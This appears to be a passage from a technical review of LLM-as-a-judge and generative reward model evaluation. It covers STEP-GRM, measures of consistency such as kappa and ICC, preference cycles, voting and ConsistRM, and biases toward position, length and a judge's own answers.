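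$\pi_\theta$ is the judge, and $g_t$ is the weight that a word gets in training. If the reference rubric doubles the word's probability, $g_t$ is 0.97, and training makes the word more likely. If the rubric halves the probability, $g_t$ is 0.03, and the word has almost no effect. The guidance is "privileged" because the judge has the reference rubric only during training.

The other is a probe, a separate model that judges the two answers under one criterion at a time. Its input excludes the rest of the rubric, the judge's other verdicts and the overall winner. The researchers freeze the probe before training the judge, so the two models can't adapt to each other. The judge's extra reward is the share of its single-criterion verdicts that agree with the probe's.

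Suppose the judge correctly names A as the winner and marks all four of its criteria in A's favour, but the probe's verdicts on those criteria are A, tie, B and A. The judge gets the full reward for the final verdict but only half the reward for its criteria, so marking everything in the winner's favour no longer earns the full reward.

The researchers tested the judge on HelpSteer3 and removed parts of the method to see what each contributed.

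| | Final accuracy (%) | Match with human criteria (%) | Accuracy on single principles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.75 | 30.18 | 58.62 |
| Trained on the final verdict alone | 74.93 | 27.43 | 54.28 |
| STEP-GRM without rubric guidance | 76.15 | 28.76 | 63.37 |
| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.56 | 32.47 | 56.45 |
| Full STEP-GRM | 76.68 | 35.25 | 65.75 |

Training on the final verdict alone made the judge better at picking the winning response but worse at judging single principles. The probe accounts for most of STEP-GRM's improvement on single principles, and the rubric guidance accounts for most of the improvement in its choice of criteria. The full system still got about a third of its verdicts on single principles wrong.

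Qwen3.5-Plus, a language model, turned people's written feedback into reference evaluations and then computed the last two columns. Accuracy on single principles covers only the criteria that matched a human one, so the set of criteria differs somewhat between versions of the judge. The three papers on training agree that final verdicts are not enough. Their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent tests would be, because all three trained Qwen models, tested them on HelpSteer3 and used language models to assess the reasons.

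The probe may also have learned the fault it is meant to correct. It was trained on evaluations in which a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, gave its verdicts on all the criteria and an overall winner together. If the larger model adjusted some verdicts to fit its winner, the probe learned from those too. The probe did need this training, however, because the judge averaged 79.7% on RewardBench and RM-Bench with the trained 4-billion-parameter probe and 78.9% with an untrained 32-billion-parameter model as the probe.

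The 8-billion-parameter version of STEP-GRM was a less accurate judge than C2, which is built on the same model, Qwen3-8B. STEP-GRM scored 87.2% on RewardBench and 75.7% on RM-Bench, while C2 scored 91.8% and 87.8%. Part of the gap may come from differences in testing, since the two papers used different prompts and STEP-GRM ran with Qwen3's thinking mode off.

An evaluator can use the probe's design without training a model. For a sample of comparisons, the evaluator saves the judge's joint verdicts, then requests each principle-level verdict again in a new call that contains the two answers and one principle, but not the overall verdict. The evaluator then calculates how often each set of principle-level verdicts favours the overall winner, ignoring ties. If the figure is 90% for the joint verdicts and 65% for the separate ones, the judge is probably fitting its verdicts to the winner.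 Rubric interference can also change verdicts, but there is no obvious reason it would shift them all towards the same answer.

An expert should then check the principles on which the two sets of verdicts differ, because verdicts from separate calls can also be wrong. A judge given only the accuracy principle may still mark an answer higher because it is fluent.

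## Measuring consistency and judging repeatedly

Checking a judge's consistency takes only stored answers and more judgements, without the expert labels needed to check its validity. The result also puts an upper bound on the judge's accuracy. If two runs give opposite verdicts on 20% of pairs, only one run can be right on each of those pairs, so their average accuracy is at most 90%.

### Six changes a verdict should survive

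| Change | Test | Likely cause if verdicts change |
|---|---|---|
| New sample | Send the identical prompt several times | Randomness in the judge's text |
| Swapped order | Judge each pair as A then B, and again as B then A | Sensitivity to position |
| Reworded rubric | Rephrase the instructions or criteria without changing their meaning | Sensitivity to phrasing |
| Freshly drawn principles | Have the GRM write several rubrics for one prompt, and judge several times under each | Unstable standards |
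| Another judge | Give a second model the same prompts and rubrics | Differences between the models' judgement |
| New version of the judge | Score the same stored answers with both versions | A shift in how strict the judge is |

A consistency test should change one thing at a time, after first sampling the judge repeatedly on identical prompts to get a baseline. A judge that contradicts itself on 10% of identical prompts will probably do so on about 10% of reworded ones, even if the rewording has no effect.

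### Exact agreement, kappa and intraclass correlation

Exact agreement is the share of verdicts that match. Suppose a judge grades the same 100 answers as pass or fail in two runs. It passes 85 answers both times and fails 5 both times. Of the other 10, 5 pass only in the first run and 5 only in the second. Exact agreement is 90%.

Cohen's kappa corrects this figure for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

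Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected from two unrelated runs with the same pass rates. Each run passes 90% of the answers, so unrelated runs would both pass 81% and both fail 1%, which makes $p_e = 0.82$. Kappa is therefore $(0.90 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82) = 0.44$.

The low kappa reflects a real weakness. The second run failed only five of the ten answers that the first run failed, so an evaluator who listed a model's faults from the first run would find half of them missing from the second. If the judge had instead passed 45 answers twice and failed 45 twice, agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80. Reporting the four counts with both statistics lets readers see this difference.

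Kappa also helps correct for chance when measuring agreement with people. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 judges with human labels. On MT-Bench, a set of chat comparisons, Gemini 3.1 Pro had 84.9% exact agreement but a kappa of only 0.51. Chance explains only part of that gap, because 84.9% agreement on evenly split two-way labels would give a kappa of about 0.70. The exact agreement figure leaves out pairs that people called ties, and judges probably do badly on those.

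The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical scores. It is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between the answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{judges}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}.$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{judges}}$ covers differences in strictness, and $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else. If one judge gives three answers 4, 6 and 8 and another gives them 6, 8 and 10, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.67 because the second judge scores every answer two points higher. Some versions of the ICC ignore differences in strictness, so reports should include the version used. They should also include whether the ICC is for single scores or averages, since an ICC of 0.60 for single scores rises to 0.93 for averages of nine.

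In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured these sources of variance by having 12 models score 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Differences between essays and their topics made up 60% of the variance, differences in models' overall strictness 17%, further disagreements between models on particular essays or topics 15%, and random variation between runs 8%. These shares imply an ICC of about 0.91 for two runs of one judge, but only 0.60 for two different judges.

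### New samples

Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. At 0 the model always picks the most likely word, which makes reruns more alike. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the rate of flipped verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Some variation remains at 0, and *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) names two causes in how companies run their models: servers process requests in batches, and some models route text through different internal parts.

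Stability also depends on what the judge has to decide. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most stable judge tested, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench comparisons. Verdicts are far steadier on narrow yes/no questions. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade 30 answers about codebases five times each. All five runs agreed on 99.2% of the 510 rubric items, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983.

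Software engineers wrote those items as self-contained checks, and reviewers removed the ambiguous ones, so a hastily written rubric will probably be judged less consistently. About four of the 510 items were unstable. An answer in this part of the benchmark passes only if it meets every item, so if each unstable item belonged to a different answer, up to 13% of the answers could pass on one run and fail on the next.

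A second study suggests that a grader's consistency depends partly on which model writes the rubric. In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) had models explore a codebase and write criteria for judging a software fix. GPT-5 then graded 100 criteria from each of two models, repeating each grading five times. Its verdict changed at least once on 2% of the criteria from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and on 9% of those from Qwen3-32B. The difference is only seven criteria, so some of it may be due to chance.

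The difference is plausibly due to more specific wording. When Sonnet wrote criteria without seeing the code, one criterion was whether a fix changed the code that handles certain operators without affecting others. After exploring the code, Sonnet wrote a criterion that named the exact function the fix should add, which leaves a judge much less to interpret.

Small variations between runs can still affect a close ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, used GPT-4o Mini to judge 200 examples per task ten times. The 95% confidence intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide. These intervals were narrow enough to separate strong models from weak ones, but about as wide as the typical gap between adjacent models in the ranking.

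### Swapped order and reworded rubrics

A judge's verdict is consistent under swapping if it picks the same answer in both orders. Lowering the temperature does not improve this consistency. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured swapped-order instability for Qwen3-4B at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. The instability stayed between 0.12 and 0.14 on an easy set of comparisons and at about 0.38 on a hard one. A judge can therefore give almost the same verdicts every time in one order and still give different ones when the answers are swapped. If most of those changes favour the same position, the judge has a position bias, which more runs in one order cannot remove.

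To test sensitivity to wording, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges items from a set of 880. Each judge saw an item four times, twice under one instruction and twice under a reworded one. For example, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?" The cost of rewording is the change in agreement:

$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on the identical wording}.$$

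Suppose one judge agrees with itself on 96% of identical prompts and 88% of reworded ones, a drop of 8 points. A second judge scores 70% and 68%. Its drop is only 2 points because it is so erratic that it has little agreement left to lose, so the smaller drop doesn't show that it is less sensitive to rewording. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore do not interpret the difference when a judge's agreement on identical prompts is below 0.90.

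Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks. The largest loss, about three times the next largest, came on the only task with more than two choices, in which judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5. This is another reason to prefer yes/no questions where the principle allows them.

A reworded prompt must ask the same question as the original. In an earlier version of *JudgeSense*, one instruction reversed the meaning of the answers, which made every judge look less stable. This was one of several faults that led the researchers to withdraw that version.

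Agreement with people can also hide changes in individual verdicts. Hong and colleagues tested scoring methods with the original rubric, a version with the criteria in reverse order, and a paraphrase. Agreement with human scores stayed fairly steady under RULERS and changed more for methods that simply put the rubric in the prompt. But if a paraphrase makes ten right verdicts wrong and ten wrong ones right, accuracy stays the same, so the evaluator should also compare the verdicts one by one.

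A judge's verdicts should change when the meaning of the rubric changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* found that most verdicts stayed the same after researchers reversed a criterion. A judge that ignores the rubric will pass every test that only rewords it, so testing should include a few reversed criteria as a control.

### Freshly drawn principles

The scores from a GRM that writes its own rubric can vary because it chooses different principles or because it applies the same principles differently. Suppose it writes two rubrics for one prompt and scores the same answer three times under each. If the scores are 8, 8 and 7 under the first rubric and 5, 6 and 5 under the second, most of the variation comes from the choice of principles. If the scores are scattered from 5 to 8 under both rubrics, most of it comes from the critiques, where the GRM applies the principles to the answer.

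DeepSeek-GRM generates new principles and a new critique together in every sample, so Liu and colleagues' results do not separate their effects. An evaluator who plans to reuse one saved rubric per prompt should still run this test first. Saving the rubric makes later scores repeatable, but the ranking may depend on which rubric the evaluator saved.

### Another judge or a new version

Different judges usually disagree more than two runs of the same judge do. In *SWE Atlas*, kappa was 0.74 to 0.84 between pairs of judges, compared with 0.983 between runs of one judge. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports an ICC of 0.977 for three runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, but a Krippendorff's alpha (a statistic similar to kappa) of 0.627 between two judges.

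Such disagreements can change evaluation results. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), changing the mix of judges on a panel altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across model families. The title of a preregistered study, *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), states a similar result for whole rankings. Adding a second judge shows how much the results depend on the choice of judge, but not which judge is right. Two judges can also agree because they share a fault.

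Updating a judge model means that later scores come from a different judge. Sunkavalli scored the same essays with older and newer models from the same companies.

| Change of judge | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

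Someone tracking students' progress across the second update would have seen a large decline that came only from the change in scoring. Scoring the same essays with both versions reveals such shifts. With 20 essays, this test would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, but detecting the 19-point shift would take about 100.

An update changes some essays' scores more than others. For the most uniform update, these changes had a standard deviation of 47 points. Even for that update, the average change over 20 essays has a standard error of $47/\sqrt{20} \approx 10.5$ points, too large to detect a 19-point shift reliably. With 100 essays, the standard error falls to 4.7 points.

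This test requires access to the old version. During the study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4, so the model never scored the English essays. Evaluators who rely on a company's hosted judge should therefore save its scores for a fixed set of answers before the company updates it.

### Preference cycles

A pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No ranking fits these verdicts, and any of the three answers could come last depending on which comparisons the evaluator runs.

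Random error produces cycles. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would create a cycle in 25% of triples. Stable verdicts can also produce cycles. Suppose a judge picks whichever answer wins on more criteria, and the answers rank as follows.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | A | B | C |
| Clarity | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

A judge can apply every criterion correctly and still produce a cycle of preferences. For example, response A may beat B on accuracy and brevity, B may beat C on accuracy and clarity, and C may beat A on clarity and brevity. This may be why, in *Back to Blackwell* (2026), splitting a checklist into separate judgements made cycles less common but did not eliminate them.

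In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested two older judges on answers from sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 4.0% of prompts when the three models clearly differed in quality, and on 8.5% when they were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21–23% in every case, not far from the rate expected from guessing.

Averaging over prompts removed most cycles, and the researchers found none in the overall win rates of 20 models. But the sizes of the win rates were still inconsistent, so the ranking depended on which model all the others were compared with. Comparing every model with every other model made the ranking agree better with human votes.

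Published cycle rates are hard to compare because researchers count triples differently. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), the rates on long answers were 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), no judge exceeded 1.7%, but the researchers had first removed every pair whose verdict changed with presentation order. Close pairs cause much of the cycling. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) cites work that attributes 85–90% of such violations to ties, and adds that people also tend to disagree on close pairs. Letting the judge declare a tie may reduce contradictions.

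*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) explains that scoring each answer independently rules out cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because three scores can always be ranked. A GRM that scores answers side by side could still produce cycles, because an answer's score may change with the answer beside it. For example, DeepSeek-GRM might give A an 8 beside B and a 6 beside C.

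### Voting over several judgements

When verdicts vary between runs, an evaluator can combine several. DeepSeek-GRM does this by adding up the scores. If $S_{i,j}$ is the score of answer $i$ in sample $j$, the total over $k$ samples is

$$S_i^* = \sum_{j=1}^{k} S_{i,j}.$$

Each sample has its own principles and critique, and Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before sampling so that none benefits from always coming first. A single sample often produces ties because it can give only ten different scores. Adding the scores from 32 samples gives a finer scale, with possible totals from 32 to 320.

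| Overall accuracy (%) | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed scores | 67.9 | 70.6 | 71.0 |
| Summed scores after filtering by a second model | – | 72.0 | 72.8 |

Part of the gain from 67.9 to 71.0 only recovers accuracy lost to random sampling. Voting needs samples that differ, so the researchers used a temperature of 0.5, but one judgement without random sampling scores 69.9%. Compared with that, eight votes add 0.7 points, and 32 votes add 1.1 points with 32 times as much computation. About two thirds of the improvement came from RewardBench, where accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.5%. Each half of PPE gained 0.6 points, and RMB stayed at 69.0%.

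Majority voting improves accuracy only on pairs of answers that the judge usually gets right. If the judge has a 70% chance of picking the better answer, a majority of nine independent votes is right 90% of the time. But if its chance is 30%, perhaps because the worse answer is longer, the majority is right 10% of the time. In *RubricBench*, sampling more rubrics brought no lasting gain, probably because the models kept missing the same requirements.

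Votes of 8 to 0 and 5 to 3 produce the same winner, but reviewing the 5 to 3 case is a better use of a human reviewer's time. The evaluator should also measure the consistency of the whole procedure. If the final verdict comes from eight votes, this means repeating all eight and comparing the two final verdicts.

### Filtering judgements with a meta reward model

Some samples contain poor principles or a faulty critique, and a plain sum gives them the same weight as the others. Liu and colleagues trained a second, scalar model, the meta reward model, to filter them out. It predicts whether a judgement's scores match the preference label. Its training data included right and wrong judgements from DeepSeek-GRM. For a new comparison, it rates all the samples, and the procedure adds up only the scores from the highest-rated ones.

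Suppose four samples give answers A and B these scores.

| Sample | A | B | Kept by the meta model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | no |
| 2 | 9 | 6 | no |
| 3 | 6 | 7 | yes |
| 4 | 6 | 7 | yes |
| Total of all four | 28 | 27 | |
| Total of the kept samples | 12 | 14 | |

The full sum favours A by 28 to 27, and the filtered sum favours B by 14 to 12. Counting wins would also favour B, by two to one with one tie. The full sum favours A only because of the wide gap between the scores in the second sample. That gap may mean that the judge made a mistake, or that it noticed a dangerous error in B that it missed in the other samples. Filtering improves the result only if the meta model can tell these cases apart.

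Filtering usually improved accuracy on the benchmarks. A vote of all 32 sampled judgements was 71.0% accurate, and keeping only the 16 rated highest raised this to 72.8%. The number kept mattered little. Keeping 8 gave 72.7%, and the top-rated judgement alone gave 71.5%, which was still better than the vote of all 32.

The filter makes evaluations harder to check because the meta model gives no reasons. A reader can see why a judgement favoured B but not why the procedure discarded the judgements that favoured A. The meta model also learned from preference labels, so it may share their biases, such as a bias towards long answers. An evaluator should store every sample, report how often filtering changes the winner, and have a person check some of those cases.

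### ConsistRM: training a judge on its own agreement

Voting uses extra compute at every judgement to make verdicts more consistent. *ConsistRM* instead presents a method intended to train the model to be consistent, using the model's own past and current verdicts in place of human preference labels.

For each training pair, the model writes eight judgements. Let $y_j$ be $+1$ if judgement $j$ prefers the second answer and $-1$ if it prefers the first. The training label $\hat y$ combines the average of these verdicts with the average label the pair received in earlier rounds:

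$$\hat y = \text{sign}\big(\bar y_{\text{now}} + \bar y_{\text{past}}\big).$$

Suppose three of the eight current judgements prefer the second answer, so $\bar y_{\text{now}} = -0.25$. If three of four earlier labels preferred it, $\bar y_{\text{past}} = 0.5$. The sum is positive, so the three current judgements that prefer the second answer receive $+1$ and the other five receive $-1$. The past labels stop a brief shift in the judgements from dominating training. If the two averages sum to zero, no judgement receives a reward.

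A second reward encourages critiques that give similar reasons. A program compares the critiques' meanings, and the critiques most like the others receive an extra 0.1 if their verdict matches the label.

| Average accuracy on five benchmarks (%) | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.6 | 70.9 |
| Reinforcement learning on labelled preferences | 69.8 | 72.5 |
| ConsistRM | 71.0 | 73.5 |

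ConsistRM beat training on labelled preferences by 1.0 to 1.6 points on four base models. Past labels contributed most, since removing them lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average by 3.2 points. Verdicts also changed less often when the order of the responses was reversed. When a verdict counted as correct only if it was right in both orders, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 59.9% on RewardBench and JudgeBench before training, 61.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning, and 65.2% with ConsistRM. This measure requires accuracy as well as consistency, so not all of the gain comes from greater consistency.

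The risk of this method is that a model that consistently prefers the wrong answer will train itself to keep preferring it. The accuracy gains suggest that the model's usual verdict was right often enough on these benchmarks for the training to help. In a field where the model starts out mostly wrong, the same training could make it less accurate while raising its score on a consistency test.

### Why stable verdicts can still be wrong

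Sunkavalli directly tested the difference between consistency and accuracy, having preregistered the hypotheses and most of the analysis. Nine of the 12 judges met the study's standard for repeatability with a single run, and the other three needed two. But the judges differed greatly in strictness. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human scores on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below.

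Repetition can't remove such an offset. The typical error of an average of $k$ runs, $E_k$, has two parts:

$$E_k^2 = B^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}.$$

Here $B$ is the error that every run repeats, and $\sigma^2$ is the random variance between runs. With three runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's typical error was 243 points. If its random variance equaled the average across judges, 1,877, its error would be about 246 points with one run and 242 with unlimited runs. Sunkavalli notes that repeating runs makes an estimate more precise but doesn't remove its bias.

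The human scores for the Portuguese essays came from practice websites, with no record of who gave them, so they are an uncertain standard. The English scores are a better standard because two trained people scored each essay. The best model judge agreed with one human rater more closely than the other human did on only one of four essay sets.

A constant offset in a judge's scores cancels out when comparing two models on the same prompts, but it matters a great deal when scores are held to a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against human scores. After Sunkavalli used 100 human-scored essays to correct the model's average score, it wrongly failed only 10% but now wrongly passed another 16%.

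Smaller judges that run locally show an even wider gap. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had nine people and two models score 300 answers from 0 to 100. Each model scored every answer three times.

| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from human score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |

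The more repeatable judge was less accurate. On mathematics questions, LLaMA-3-8B's scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human scores. Both judges are old, and a very small version of GPT-2 wrote all the answers, so the figures are weak evidence about current judges comparing strong models. The human scores were also surprisingly consistent across annotators, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.62 to 0.77 for the trained raters of the English essays. Perhaps many of the answers were plainly bad, which would make the judges' failure to match people more striking.

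A rubric can produce consistent grades and still test for the wrong things. In the study of agentic rubrics, GPT-5 gave almost identical grades on Sonnet's criteria every time. But when a software fix passed its tests and scored poorly on the rubric, GPT-5 judged 46% of the failed criteria to be of little use. Some required one particular solution when another would have worked.

Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues measured agreement with people separately from agreement between runs. For *SWE Atlas*, people and three candidate judges graded the same 200 rubric items. Kappa between the judge's verdicts and the human ones was 0.78 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.84 for GPT-5 and 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers chose Opus 4.5 as the benchmark's judge.

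## Finding and reducing bias

Bias is error that points the same way each time, so repeating a judgement does not remove it. Model $m$'s average score can be written as

$$\bar s_m = q_m + b + d_m + e_m.$$

Here $q_m$ is the quality the evaluator wants to measure, $b$ is bias that affects every model's answers equally, $d_m$ is bias that affects only model $m$'s answers, and $e_m$ is random error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. When the evaluator subtracts one model's average from another's, $b$ cancels but the difference between the two $d$ terms remains. A judge that adds half a point to only one model's answers can therefore put the wrong model first, which wouldn't happen if it added half a point to every answer.

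### Position

Running the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped the second time, exposes position bias. A judge with this bias often picks the same position both times.

*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* used this test on four judges that compared summaries of news articles. The judges picked the same position in both orders on 24% to 53% of pairs, and which position they favoured depended partly on the prompt's layout. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position in both orders on 52% of pairs and the second position on 1%. When the article came last, it picked the first position in both orders on 7% of pairs and the second on 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the position next to the article.

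The direction of a judge's position bias can also differ between studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries, it chose the second position in both orders on 273 pairs and the first position on only 27. Evaluators should therefore measure position bias with the exact prompt they plan to use.

The size of the bias varies widely too. Norman and colleagues measured how far the win share of the answer shown first was from 50% on MT-Bench. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B was also the most repeatable judge they tested. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the same models may behave differently in normal use.

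Judges can show position bias even when they are able to find a difference in quality, though in other cases it may be what they fall back on when they can't. In *Tampered ML* (2026), judges chose between a sound machine-learning study design and a version with a planted flaw. Sometimes a judge chose the sound design in only one of the two orders. When this happened with the more capable judges, they had identified the flaw over 86% of the time in the order where they chose correctly, but they still chose the flawed design in the other order.

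Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results removes the advantage a model gets from always being shown in the same position. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose the first summary in 76% of its verdicts, so a model whose summaries were always shown first would win about three quarters of its comparisons with an equally good rival. Averaging over both orders brings that win rate back to half, but it does not recover the information lost on pairs where position decided the verdict.

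*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used a simple classifier to predict, from a judge's internal activations in a single run, whether its verdict would change if the order of the pair were reversed. The method requires access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give for hosted judges.

In the summary study, adding a tie option alone increased disagreement between the two orders in six of eight settings. The researchers then had judges compare the summaries on four criteria, write an analysis before each verdict, and declare ties where needed. Disagreement was 44% to 65% lower than when judges used the same criteria without the analysis or the tie option. Compared with an ordinary overall verdict, disagreement fell in seven of the eight settings but rose from 28% to 36% in the eighth, which used GPT-4o-mini. Much of the added consistency came from ties, since judges using the full procedure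 picked the same winner in both orders on only 9% to 29% of comparisons. Without human labels, we cannot tell how many of the ties were correct.

A judge that scores one answer at a time may favour a score because of its place in the list of options, even though there is no order of answers to bias it. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a system that shuffles the options to counter this bias.

### Length and formatting

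Longer answers often score higher, and some deserve to because they contain more. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) had six judge configurations grade answers to 24 exam questions, mostly with the official answer in the rubric. Among answers to the same question, the correlation between length and score was typically 0.60 to 0.74. Yet Claude Sonnet 5's answers were 2.3 times as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's and earned almost the same average, 0.875 of full marks against 0.868. Longer answers to a given question probably scored higher because they covered more of the required points, and the judges probably gave no credit for extra words.

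Studies of open-ended answers disagree about the size of the bias toward longer answers. In the summary study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. When the researchers had the models rewrite each summary to about a tenth of the article's length, the longer one won only 57%. Rewriting also changed the content, so the drop doesn't measure length bias alone. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in a ranking of eight, after controlling for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and the answer's position. Some of that gain may reflect more complete advice.

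By contrast, Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 judges. These are surprisingly low, because even an unbiased judge should often prefer the fuller answer. They used a single prompt and caution against applying the result elsewhere.

A better test keeps the content fixed. To check for length bias, the tester adds sentences that only repeat what an answer already says and sees whether its score rises. To check for formatting bias, the tester removes the headings, bold text and bullet points without changing the words. Length and formatting should be tested separately because a benchmark score can mix their effects. For example, the score for the hard part of RM-Bench averages over pairs in which the worse answer is longer, more heavily formatted, or both.

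An evaluator can control for length by comparing win rates on pairs of similar length, or by using a statistical correction such as AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. These methods avoid rewriting stored answers to a common length, which would mean evaluating text that the models didn't produce. But they can hide a real advantage if one model is better because it explains more, so the evaluator should report the uncorrected result alongside the corrected one.

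### A judge's preference for its own answers

A judge that ranks its own answers highly may simply write good answers. To separate quality from bias, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models each answered 620 questions from practising physicians, then ranked all eight answers without seeing who wrote them. The measure of self-preference is

$$D = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \ne j} r_k - r_j,$$

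where $r_j$ is the rank that model $j$ gave its own answer and $r_k$ is the rank that another judge gave the same answer. If a model ranks its answer second and the others rank it fourth on average, $D$ is 2.

The average was 1.22 places, and all eight judges favoured their own answers. The table shows five of the judges, with two other measures for comparison. The score difference is the judge's score for its own answers minus the other judges' average score for them, on a scale from 0 to 5. The win rate is how often the judge ranked its own answer above a competitor's.

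| Judge | Places gained | Score difference | Own-answer win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8 |

The win rate is a poor measure of bias. Claude Opus 5 nearly always ranked its own answers above its rivals', but the other judges also ranked its answers highest overall. The Qwen models seldom won in their own rankings, yet both ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did. Raw scores can also mislead, because a strict judge may give its own answers low scores and still favour them over everyone else's. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) therefore fits a statistical model to estimate how many points a judge adds to its own answers, after allowing for the judge's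 strictness, the producer's general quality and the particular item.

Ansari and colleagues' measure has limits. Every judge that moves its own answer up pushes others down, which would inflate the figure by about a seventh if all the judges were equally biased. The results also can't show which judges were right, because physicians have not finished reviewing the answers.

Hiding the models' names does little to reduce self-preference. When the researchers revealed the names, it fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15, so judges must be responding to something in the text, such as its style or kind of evidence. Earlier work cited by Ansari and colleagues found that judges favour text they find predictable. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) found that self-preference was more closely linked to length and to a judge's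 ability to recognise its own writing than to predictability.

Pombal and colleagues also tested whether self-preference persists when judges apply yes/no criteria. They measured how often a judge wrongly passed answers on criteria they had failed, then divided the rate for the judge's own answers by the rate for unrelated models' answers. A judge that wrongly passes 15% of its own failures and 10% of unrelated models' failures would have a ratio of 1.5.

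On programming tasks, where unit tests settle each criterion, the ratio was 20 for GPT-5 and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, so its ratio is between two small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the excess was statistically clear for only two. On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 more points out of 100 than it would have if it had treated itself like other models. The reference scores came from a majority vote of five model judges, which may itself be biased.

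Judges do not always favor their own answers. On HealthBench, Llama judges graded their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models. Lin found no family preference on exam questions, where GPT-5.6 Luna scored its own answers 0.874 and Claude's 0.886.

### Panels of judges from several families

If five judges from different model families score every answer, each judge's preference for its own family counts for only a fifth of the average. Pombal and colleagues found that a five-family panel voting by majority was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference without eliminating it. The judges' accuracy mattered more than the variety of families.

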